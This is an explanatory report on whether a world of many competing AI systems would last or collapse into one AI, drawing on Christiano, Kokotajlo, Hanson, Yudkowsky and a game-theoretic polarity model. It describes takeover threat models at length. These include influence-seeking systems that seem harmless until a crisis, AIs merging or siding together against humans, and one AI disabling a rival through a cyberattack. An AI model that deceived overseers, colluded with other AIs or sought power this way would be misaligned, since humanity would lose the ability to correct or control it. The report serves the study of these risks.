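# Whether a World of Many Competing AI Systems Would Last or End in a Single AI Takeover

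## What is a multipolar AI world, and what would its collapse be?

A multipolar AI world is one in which several AI systems, or the people and organisations that own them, hold comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. In a unipolar world, one agent, or one bloc acting as a single agent, can impose its will on everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for the unipolar case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

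Whether an AI world is multipolar depends on how power is divided rather than on the number of systems. A million copies of one model that all pursue the same goal could make up a single pole. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on how many AIs will end up in charge, distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few systems from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless ones. Game theory is suited to studying the oligopoly, while economics and evolutionary biology are suited to studying the diluted world. A few systems could end their rivalry through one private agreement, whereas millions would need something broader, such as shared values.

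Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. Authors draw these lines in different places. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports that he defines fast as minutes to days, moderate as months or years, and slow as decades or centuries. Much of what people now call a slow takeoff is therefore "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

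A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and resources large enough to allow complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

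An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. A takeover is the point at which AI systems hold power that humans can no longer take back. It doesn't require one system to dominate the others. In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, though, both happen together. One misaligned system becomes superintelligent almost overnight and gains a decisive strategic advantage, so the world becomes unipolar and humans lose control in the same week.

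### Christiano's two stories

The standard account of an AI takeover without a single dominant system is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It argues that catastrophe will probably not take the form of one powerful, malicious system catching its creators by surprise, and it describes the alternative in two parts.

Part one starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice more easily than it can teach a system to help Bob work out whether he should, because the result of persuasion shows up quickly. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, so companies and governments increasingly rely on proxies. For a while, people fix problems as they appear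 by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and need automated trial and error too.

The proxies then stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Law enforcement reduces complaints by suppressing them. Corporations earn profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and when investors try to do some good with their returns, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". It is the purest case of slow failure, the gradual loss of human control to many AI systems with no single decisive event at the start.

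Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, classify the systems in part one as highly capable agents, meaning systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal.

Part two adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies (rules for turning what a system observes into what it does) and keeps the ones that score well. An influence-seeking policy would score well, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano finds it very plausible that such policies would appear by default, though he doesn't claim to know how often. They would be hard to weed out, because if people hand more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

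These systems provide useful services and look harmless until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. They then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a breakdown than from continuing to behave. A shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a few failures, which cause others. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure" and the ending "going out with a bang". The takeover could also be bloodless, with military leaders issuing an order one day and finding that it has no effect.

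The stories sound gentler than they are. One commenter on the post complained that its wording leads readers to imagine a future without robot armies, when the commenter expected any effective army to be robotic by then. Neither story is a fringe view among specialists. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each form it might have taken. The mean estimates were 18% for part one, 16% for part two, and 16% for the classic single superintelligence. The survey dates from around 2021, before today's systems, and gives no evidence about what the AIs would do to each other afterwards.

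### Why many AIs might not stay many

Christiano's account mostly ends with many AI systems in charge. In part one he imagines human values surviving as one weak force among many by the time civilisation spreads through the stars, which assumes that many competing forces last that long. Critics who expect a fast takeoff think that humans slowly losing influence to many AI systems would at best be a stage on the way to a world with one AI, or one bloc of AIs, at the top.

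The simplest argument that a multipolar world would eventually become a singleton is that the change is hard to reverse. *Paths to singleton*, a blog essay, argues that a singleton is overwhelmingly likely to be stable once it exists, while a multipolar world might persist or might turn into a singleton. If change is possible in only that direction, a singleton becomes more likely over time. For illustration, if a multipolar world had a 2% chance each year of becoming unipolar and no chance of changing back, the probability that it was still multipolar after *n* years would be 0.98ⁿ. That is about 36% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred, and it continues to fall towards zero.

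The argument has two weak points. The first is its assumption that the yearly risk does not fall. If the risk starts at 2% and halves every decade, the same calculation gives the world about a two-in-three chance of staying multipolar forever. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the early years are unusually dangerous and whether the danger then fades. The second is its assumption that a singleton would be stable. Bostrom was more cautious, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allow it to suppress every internal challenge.

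Bostrom also thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth eventually forms a singleton. This is consistent with a multipolar period of several centuries beforehand. *Superintelligence 17*, another guide from the same reading group, calls the economist Robin Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the opposing view, that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

There are three ways the collapse could happen, and they need quite different things to be true.

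**One system outgrows the rest.** Clarke and Martin summarise a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that begins much like Christiano's, with many misaligned systems spread through the economy and no sudden jump in capability. Then one AI buys more computing hardware and invests more in improving itself, which lets it do more research, pull further ahead, and finally defeat all opposition. This requires a lead that compounds, because a three-month lead stays at three months if every system improves at the same rate.

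**Many systems combine.** The first commenter under *What failure looks like* suggested that AIs could merge their goals and become clones of one another, which would spare them the coordination costs that limit human organisations. In this scenario, some countries would forbid such mergers, but others would permit them for the competitive advantage and end up with a whole economy under one AI, which would eventually gain a decisive advantage over humanity. No AI would need to outgrow the others first. Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that capable AIs would side with each other against humans. Combination could also be peaceful and even welcome. *Superintelligence* lists unification by treaty as one way a multipolar world could become a singleton.

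**The systems fight until one is left.** A winner on this route doesn't need faster growth or allies, as long as it survives and its rivals don't. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a cyberattack on a competing laboratory as the quickest weapon. The attack could delete the rival model or plant small bugs that degrade it without anyone noticing. Fighting is also the route least likely to lead to a unipolar world, because it can end in stalemate or general ruin.

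Christiano replied that merging was a risk factor that compounds the danger he was describing, and one of many ways the details could differ without changing "the broad outline". The commenter disagreed, and thought that AIs coordinating too well was a separate problem from AIs having bad goals. If merging is only an aggravating factor, solving alignment takes care of it, but if it's a separate problem, a world full of reasonably well-behaved AIs could still end up with one AI in charge of everything.

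Whether a multipolar world lasts also affects how many mistakes humanity can recover from. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes alignment in a singleton world as "single shot", because if the one system that wins has the wrong goals, nobody gets another try. In a lasting multipolar world, a badly aligned early system matters less, because better ones soon replace it and people learn from the failure. If the multipolar world lasts only five years, people have only those five years to correct mistakes this way.

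### Who holds power, and whether humans do

Power among AIs can be concentrated or spread out, and in either case humans can keep control or lose it. Published scenarios exist for all four combinations. The two in which humans keep control draw on Bostrom and on *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that imagines a continuous but quick takeoff involving millions of AI assistants.

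| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Power among AIs concentrated** | Bostrom's singleton whose inhabitants, or their elected representatives, set its goals | Kokotajlo's scenario, as Clarke and Martin summarise it: one AI pulls ahead and defeats all opposition |
| **Power among AIs spread out** | "The Good Ending" in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*: millions of AIs do as people ask | Part one of *What failure looks like*: many AIs pursue poor proxies |

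The top-left cell needs a generous reading. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, which clearly belongs there, and a friendly superintelligent machine, which belongs only if people can still change its goals, even though by definition no other entity can thwart its plans. In the Good Ending, people ask AIs under their control to find a way to defuse superweapons before the technology gets beyond them, and the AIs succeed. Humans don't necessarily understand what is keeping them safe. The AIs still listen to a human government, and if several countries remain, their AIs have agreed to respect the countries' independence. The bottom-right cell could also include Andrew Critch's "production web", in which automated industries maximise output until they use up what humans need to live.

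On this grid, the instability objection is that worlds in the bottom row move to the top row. That alone doesn't determine which column they end up in. A world of many obedient AIs could unite under a democratic treaty, and multipolarity would then collapse without anyone being overthrown.

Collapse would still matter after humans had lost control. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* includes an intermediate scenario in which AIs with many different values run most of the economy but find it useful to keep something like the present legal order. Humans end up in a position like that of Native Americans in the modern United States, poor and with little power, but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Kokotajlo, who was consulted for the essay and worked at OpenAI at the time, put the chance of something like this at only about 5%. The arrangement depends on there being many AI factions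 that each want the law to hold. If one faction could overpower the others, humans would keep their rights only if it chose to respect them.

### Does a coalition count as one?

Authors disagree about whether AIs that join forces have made the world unipolar, partly because they define the term differently. Bostrom defines a singleton broadly. It "need not be monolithic" and can contain many independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. A shared set of values, or a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another, would also qualify if it coordinated behaviour across the whole world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* is similarly broad, treating the scenario forecast AI 2027 as a singleton story even in the branch where the leading American AI forms a coalition with its Chinese counterpart and the two split the world.

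Clarke and Martin use the word more narrowly. They classify another of Critch's scenarios, the "flash economy", as multipolar. In that scenario, several superintelligent systems avoid conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into conical sectors. Clarke and Martin think this agreement locks in multipolarity.

From here on, this report partly follows Bostrom's usage. A bloc of AIs makes the world unipolar if it acts as a single agent and can impose its will on everyone else, even if its members began with different goals. If the parties only divide territory, the world stays multipolar as long as each runs its own share and could still turn on the others. By that test, Critch's sectors stay multipolar, and the status of AI 2027's coalition depends on whether its two AIs merge or only divide territory. The Good Ending is a borderline case, because Bostrom could fairly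 call it a singleton if its AIs' agreement became one that no country could ever leave. An alliance that lasts for one campaign against humans and then breaks up makes the world unipolar only while it holds, though the humans' loss of control would continue afterward.

### Where the two camps overlap

Christiano takes seriously both slow decay among many AIs and a sudden coup. In *What failure looks like*, he conceded that a fast enough takeoff would move his expectations towards the "caricature" he was arguing against. He went further three years later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky. Christiano (2022) agreed there is a "good chance" that catastrophe looks like an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempower humans, who get little opportunity to resist. He thought people tend to round this risk down to duller stories. He also expected less than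 a year to pass between a world where AI only does research and development and one with killer robots everywhere.

Christiano rejects the idea that doom would unfold rapidly from the failure of a single system. By the time any AI could decisively overpower humans with nanotechnology, he argues, other AI systems will have either killed people in more mundane ways or greatly advanced human research. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* similarly describes a world that humans find hard to follow, with very many AI systems, each deeply expert in its own domain. He and Yudkowsky can therefore both expect a sudden end, but they disagree about whether, just before it, one AI would be far ahead of everything else or have many near-equals.

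## Could one AI pull far enough ahead of its rivals to take over?

One system can outgrow the rest only if it keeps or widens its lead while every rival is improving too. In blog posts written mostly in late 2008 and collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether this would happen. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so quickly, and so much on its own, that it leaves everything else behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later essay comparing their predictions, quotes his definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson also expected AI to speed up growth, but across the whole economy.

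### One project or the whole economy

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that builds tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret, uses them to make further improvements many times over, and reveals itself only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He thought investors should be very skeptical of such a plan. As a real example, he looked at Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools would be unusually good at improving one another, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It's hard to think of a better head start on a general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing any rivals. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large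 community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed what makes the best competitor in a race win by a wide margin. The margin grows if competitors start with unequal resources, if earlier wins help with later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if firms buy inputs from one another, share standards, or can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he later asked Bostrom what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate.

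Yudkowsky thought history was a poor guide because almost nothing in it had improved the process that produced the improvements. Evolution produced brains that did not redesign evolution, and humans produced science without redesigning their own brains. An AI that understood its own design could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing, so each gain would speed up the next. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the speed grew with the distance already covered, that distance would increase exponentially instead of linearly. On this view, Engelbart's tools did not lead to accelerating progress because the human brains using them stayed the same.

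Even if one AI improved itself quickly, its rivals could copy or buy each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs that each form a concept of an apple, for example, store it in what amounts to two different languages. He expected a similar barrier to stop them from trading improvements to their source code. He pointed out that in 2008 a programmer writing a new AI could obtain raw data but could not buy ready-made "cognitive content", the knowledge and skills inside another system. If that remained true, an AI's improvements to itself would stay with it and help it make further improvements.

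Developments since then count against him on this point. Developers can now download and build on trained models whose weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) are public. The leading laboratories also mostly use variants of one architecture, the transformer, so an idea that works for one laboratory has a good chance of working for another. Yudkowsky did better on breadth, since today's leading models are generalists. He doubted that the world would fill up with specialists that each matched humans in only one field, because he thought a system able to do biology research would need a general mind that could learn many other jobs.

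He also had a fallback argument, which bears on whether humans lose control but doesn't support the claim that one AI wins. If AIs trade improvements freely and the whole economy takes off together, biological humans still can't install the upgrades, so they become like a country in which nobody can invest. That is close to slow failure, and it could happen in a world with many competing AIs.

Speed also affects whether others could stop the AI. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of". By then the debate was as much about secrecy and politics as computer science, and Daniel Kokotajlo took it up at about that point.

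### A lead of months in a faster world

In 2019, many people who expected a slow takeoff thought no single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, because others would always be only slightly behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

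Kokotajlo started from military history. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 90% chance of winning. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and a fighter plane could have shot down planes from thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that a thirty-year lead is enough in an industrial world. The equivalent lead is three years if progress runs ten times faster and 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it runs a hundred times faster, and leads of that size are common in technology.

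The project would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo imagined a set of projects that each discover innovations and decide whether to publish them. Every project can use all the published innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations has the most to work with, even though the others together discover more. This was his reply to Hanson's kind of objection, since the leader only has to keep its own discoveries private, not out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

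He thought one AI could pull far enough ahead of its rivals to take over. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't speed up a hundredfold along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Investors and parent companies had also been willing to fund AI projects through years of losses. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial inventions secret, but it had to keep a whole economy quiet for decades, whereas an AI company would need to keep one organisation quiet for a few years.

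In his example, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months through leaks, spying and sales. He wrote that six months would then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50. A six-month lead matches thirty industrial years only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so the scenario works only in the upper part of Christiano's range.

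The historical claim is weaker than the example of the ships suggests. Kokotajlo suggested that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would be about 400 points stronger than the whole world. But it would have lost the trade that supplied its fuel and materials, and European industry in 1910 couldn't have made the right replacements, so its tanks might have run out of fuel before it finished the conquest. The United States also had a large technological lead when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, and the war ended in its political defeat.

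### The mistake about leads

Kokotajlo found a more basic error himself a few months later. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader finds new ones faster because it has more to build on. Its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first.

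Suppose the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public discoveries. Most of its acceleration then comes from discoveries that help the follower equally. The leader's capability advantage grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically, because public discoveries soon let the follower make the same amount of progress in far less time.

Some round numbers show how badly this damages the original argument. If the field produces 100 ideas a year, a leader three years ahead has 300 ideas that its rivals lack. If the field speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of only 0.3 years. Kokotajlo's argument required a three-year lead at the faster speed, or 3,000 ideas, ten times what the leader has. So, as he put it, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead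 into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

He concluded that the original argument was wrong. In the discussion below the review he went further and described "a strong automatic force" against decisive strategic advantage to the extent that takeoff is spread over many projects. But he didn't abandon the conclusion altogether. He still believed that a thirty-year lead had been enough in the industrial era and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. He also thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. And he still guessed that such an advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

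Christiano accepted that a major world power could gain a decisive advantage and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that a company, perhaps one that its own AIs had already taken over, wouldn't need to fight the US government because it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

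By then he had become less interested in single leaders than in points of no return, after which people can no longer steer events. Although he was the debate's best-known defender of the idea that a slow takeoff could produce a single winner, the disaster he now found most plausible was a version of the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which powerful AI systems join together to overthrow the existing order.

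### Why a constant lag can still become a huge gap

The car analogy leaves out an important possibility. In Kokotajlo's model a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it has, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky expected something faster. A simple equation covers both cases:

dx/dt = x^(1+b)

Here x is a project's capability, the left side is how fast it improves, and b measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If the leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the follower with 1.0, both follow the same equation, and neither copies the other, the results after 0.9 units of time depend almost entirely on b.

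| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of growth | Steady additions | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
| Leader at t = 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 110 |
| Follower at t = 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Leader's ratio to follower | 1.05 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Follower's time lag | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

With b = −1, both projects gain the same amount in each period, so the ratio of their capabilities shrinks toward 1. With b = 0, the ratio stays at 1.1. With b = 1, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is a project's starting capability, and the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower by t = 0.9.

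In every column, the follower passes each milestone exactly as long after the leader as it did at the start. The ratio rises so sharply when b = 1 because capability grows so much during that fixed lag. A twelve-week lead is worth a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every two weeks. Knowing how many months one developer trails another therefore helps little in judging who could dominate whom unless we also know the speed of progress.

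The equation with b = 1 can't hold for long, because it sends the leader's capability to infinity at t = 0.91, and real systems are limited by hardware, energy and physics. If growth stops at a ceiling of 1,000, the leader gets there when the follower has reached only about 11, a ratio of more than 90. The follower reaches the same ceiling 0.091 time units later, one lag after the leader. A head start in explosive growth therefore gives the leader a very large but brief advantage. If the original lag was three months, the leader has about three months to use that advantage before the follower catches up.

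### What decides whether the lead grows

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about the value of b. *New report*, the announcement of a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, links whether one project or the whole economy would foom to the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence.

The economics of innovation offers a way to break b into parts. Let progress depend on research effort R and on the capability already achieved:

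dx/dt = R^λ · x^(1−β)

The number λ is below 1 if doubling the researchers less than doubles the output, because they duplicate work or wait for one another. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AIs do all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to capability, R becomes x and the equation reduces to the earlier one with b = λ − β. A takeoff feeds on itself only if the gain from extra researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

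A fixed supply of chips can prevent an explosion. Suppose research needs experiments as well as thinking, and the fixed chip supply means that effort grows only with the square root of capability. Then b = λ/2 − β. With illustrative values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, b is 0.3 if thinking alone is enough, which leads to an explosion. If research also needs experiments, b is −0.1, and the ratio of the leader's capability to its rivals' slowly falls.

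Hanson and Yudkowsky had very little evidence about these numbers. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that improvements to minds had not become drastically harder to find up to the human level, because the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and, he thought, took only modest selection pressure to produce. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. Yudkowsky also thought that correcting the human mind's visible flaws, such as time spent on red herrings and silly ideas, would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. A comment on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson's own, identifies architecture as the underlying issue. Yudkowsky believed that a better basic design, which one team can keep secret, could make one project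 grow much faster than the others. Hanson thought that the accumulated content of a mind mattered more, and content on that scale usually comes from everybody.

Copying is the other half of the dispute. Suppose the follower, besides doing its own research, closes a fraction c of the remaining gap in each unit of time by reading papers, hiring staff, stealing files or imitating products. If both projects are growing at rate g and the leader is only slightly ahead, the leader's percentage advantage grows when

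b × g > c

and shrinks when it is smaller. This one line holds most of what Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo were arguing about. If b is zero or negative, any copying at all erodes the lead. If b is positive, copying wins while growth is slow and loses once growth is fast enough. Take c = 2 per year, which means that copying alone would halve the gap about every four months, and b = 0.5. The lead then shrinks until growth reaches 4 per year, a doubling time of about nine weeks, and widens after that.

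The inequality also supports part of Kokotajlo's original argument. He said that spies and leaks would not speed up in step with AI research, which amounts to saying that c stays constant while g rises. But he was wrong to leave out public research. When 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower has access to them too, and the leader's private feedback loop is too weak for it to pull away. A single project can pull away only if most of the research that matters happens inside it. Laboratories that stopped publishing and handed their research to their own AIs would be much closer to that condition than the open field of 2019 was.

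An AI project that keeps its technology to itself still needs money for chips, energy and other firms' products. If the technology is really valuable, rivals that sell theirs can use the proceeds to buy more computing power, so the project falls behind on hardware. Kokotajlo replied that investors could fund the project through a gap of a few years. That is plausible while AI is a small part of the economy. It gets harder if AI is making the whole economy grow quickly, since today's rich investors may be relatively poor in three years unless they own part of the boom.

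Concentration of computing power could matter more than secrecy, because a rival can quickly steal an algorithm but not a data centre. However, a project could have more computing power than any single rival and still have far less than all of them combined. Exceeding that combined total would take a large share of the world's spending once computing is a large part of the economy, and an organisation of that size would look more like a bloc of states than a company.

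Public comparisons of AI models can mislead about the size of the leader's lead, because they rank released systems, while the race described here is between the systems developers use internally for their own research. If the leader holds back its best model and the follower releases its own at once, the public gap understates the real one. If a freely downloadable model trails the best released system by some months, that lag shows how long the field took to catch up with what was public, but secrets may last longer.

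### How much superiority is enough

Nobody knows how large a capability lead an AI would need to take over, so a ratio of 11 or 90 doesn't settle the question. Hanson noted that the world contains about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so an AI would need roughly that much more capacity than one person to take over by brute force, and more if its opponents also had AIs. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review proposed an upper limit of half the world's economic output, since a project controlling more than that could probably win by ordinary military force. This limit is useful because it doesn't assume any new weapon or trick of persuasion, but the actual threshold might be far lower, since small forces with modest technical advantages have conquered large empires.

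The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein avoid the question of ratios by measuring everything in time. In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two power-seeking AIs, the second of which begins its takeoff some time after the first. The first wants to disable the second before it becomes a threat. Their model has four quantities:

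- takeoff time (TT), from an AI's creation to the point where it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence
- attack time (AT), the time needed to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), the time needed to put a defence in place
- lag time (LT), the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's

The earliest attack comes at TT + AT and the earliest defence at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the first AI wins if

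AT < LT + DT

Even if the defender can build a defence as quickly as the leader can build an attack, it is at a disadvantage because it starts later. If an attack is quicker to build than a defence, the leader wins even without a head start.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag lasts months, while attack and defence take days. They assign a 70% chance to the lag being longest and defence quickest, 20% to the lag being longest and attack quickest, and 2% to defence taking longest. The leader wins in all three cases, so the chance of a unipolar world is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, attack takes longest and the outcome depends on the exact times.

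With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 3 days, and modest uncertainty about each, the leader's chance of success falls to about 0.3%. Doubling the lag alone to 30 days raises it to about 75%. These inputs are illustrative, and the model's accuracy depends on a guess about how long an AI would need to disable a rival. Still, it shows that if attacks took about a month, two more weeks of lead could decide whether the leader succeeds.

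The guess about attack and defence comes largely from cybersecurity. An attacker needs one weakness that the defender hasn't fixed. If each side has the resources to find only one, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. But a defender with the resources to find and fix nearly all of them has the advantage. The sign of DT − AT may therefore depend on how much the weaker side has spent on security before the stronger one arrives.

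Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff also matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project has a six-month lead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape makes no difference in their model, because it changes neither the lag nor the time needed to attack or defend. This is because they assume that an attack succeeds or fails regardless of how capable the two sides are, and they acknowledge that their conclusion would change if relative capability affected the odds. Bostrom's assumption that relative capability matters looks more realistic, since a system ninety times as capable as its rival would presumably also plan its attack faster and get through defences that would stop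 an equal. If so, the growth equation and the timing model fit together, with b determining how large the leader's advantage becomes and the lag determining how long it lasts.

### Whether the leader would risk it

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next consider when it would. In their model, peace is worth 0, victory is worth 1 and a failed attack is worth −c. The leader attacks if its chance of winning is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if failure is as bad as victory is good, and 90% if failure is nine times as bad. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough. They expect victory to be far better than peace and failure only a little worse, so they conclude that leaders will usually attack. A leader that expected severe retaliation, or the loss of valuable trade, would reach a different answer. Kirk-Giannini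 and Goldstein also leave out bargaining, because they think neither AI could trust the other to keep a deal.

More competitors make an attack less attractive. A leader that wants to rule alone has to beat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92% chance against each of ten rivals and the results were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be about 43%. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because a method that breaks into one system may break into others built in the same way, so near-identical models offer less protection than the same number of independent ones. States might also ally against an obvious front-runner, adding opponents it hadn't counted.

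*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares a lead in superintelligence to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. A country that has the bomb and knows its rival will have one next year must either strike now or accept a long standoff. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947. The United States held its monopoly for four years without striking, which is the best historical evidence that a country can have a huge lead and not use it to attack. The essay attributes this restraint to American leaders not being "psychos", so it's weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would do.

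Unlike the Americans, an AI might not know that it is ahead. If it thinks there is an even chance that a rival is six months ahead of it, an attack may come too late, and planning one would leave it undefended in the meantime. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that this uncertainty pushes every AI toward defending itself, especially when there are many of them. Secrecy about unreleased systems protects the feedback loop that could let one project pull away, but it also makes it harder for that project to be sure that it has.

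## How long have multipolar orders among states lasted?

The states of ancient China competed with one another for 435 years before one of them conquered the rest. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates this order from 656 BC, when an alliance led by the state of Qi blocked the expansion of Chu, to 221 BC, when Qin founded a single empire. Hui compares it with Europe from 1495 to 1815, a period of 320 years in which several rulers tried and failed to dominate the continent.

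If the yearly risk of collapse were 2%, the illustrative figure used earlier for a multipolar world turning into a singleton, an order would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of lasting 435 years. The risk for these states must have been much lower in most years. But the Chinese case shows that an order's long survival is weak evidence that it is permanent. For about three centuries every bid for dominance failed, and then one state went from military weakness to total conquest in 135 years. Two cases also cannot establish a typical lifespan, since scholars are more likely to study systems that lasted long enough to leave good records.

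### Why threatened states balance

Balance-of-power theory tries to explain why one state rarely conquers all the others. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known modern version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements or protect the weak, so each state has to look after its own survival. When one grows threateningly strong, the others build up their economies and armies, which Waltz called internal balancing, or ally against it, which he called external balancing. He thought balancing would prevail wherever an order is anarchic and its members wish to survive, even if none of them wants a balance for its own sake. He also expected states to copy whatever worked for their rivals, which narrows the gaps between them.

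Robert Gilpin, another theorist of international politics, argued that conquest becomes more expensive as an empire grows, until each new conquest costs more than it yields. Armies weaken as they move farther from home, and conquered people resist and need governing.

Scholars disagree about how many great powers make an order most stable. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that having many is more stable. Five states have ten pairwise relationships, while two states have one, so with more states each can give less attention to any one rival and has more partners. Waltz argued that two is most stable because two great powers watch each other closely, know who their main threat is, and can't rely on others to resist it. Richard Rosecrance saw drawbacks in both arrangements and proposed a mixture. He thought a multipolar world would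 have fewer arms races but more conflicts, with outcomes that are harder to predict.

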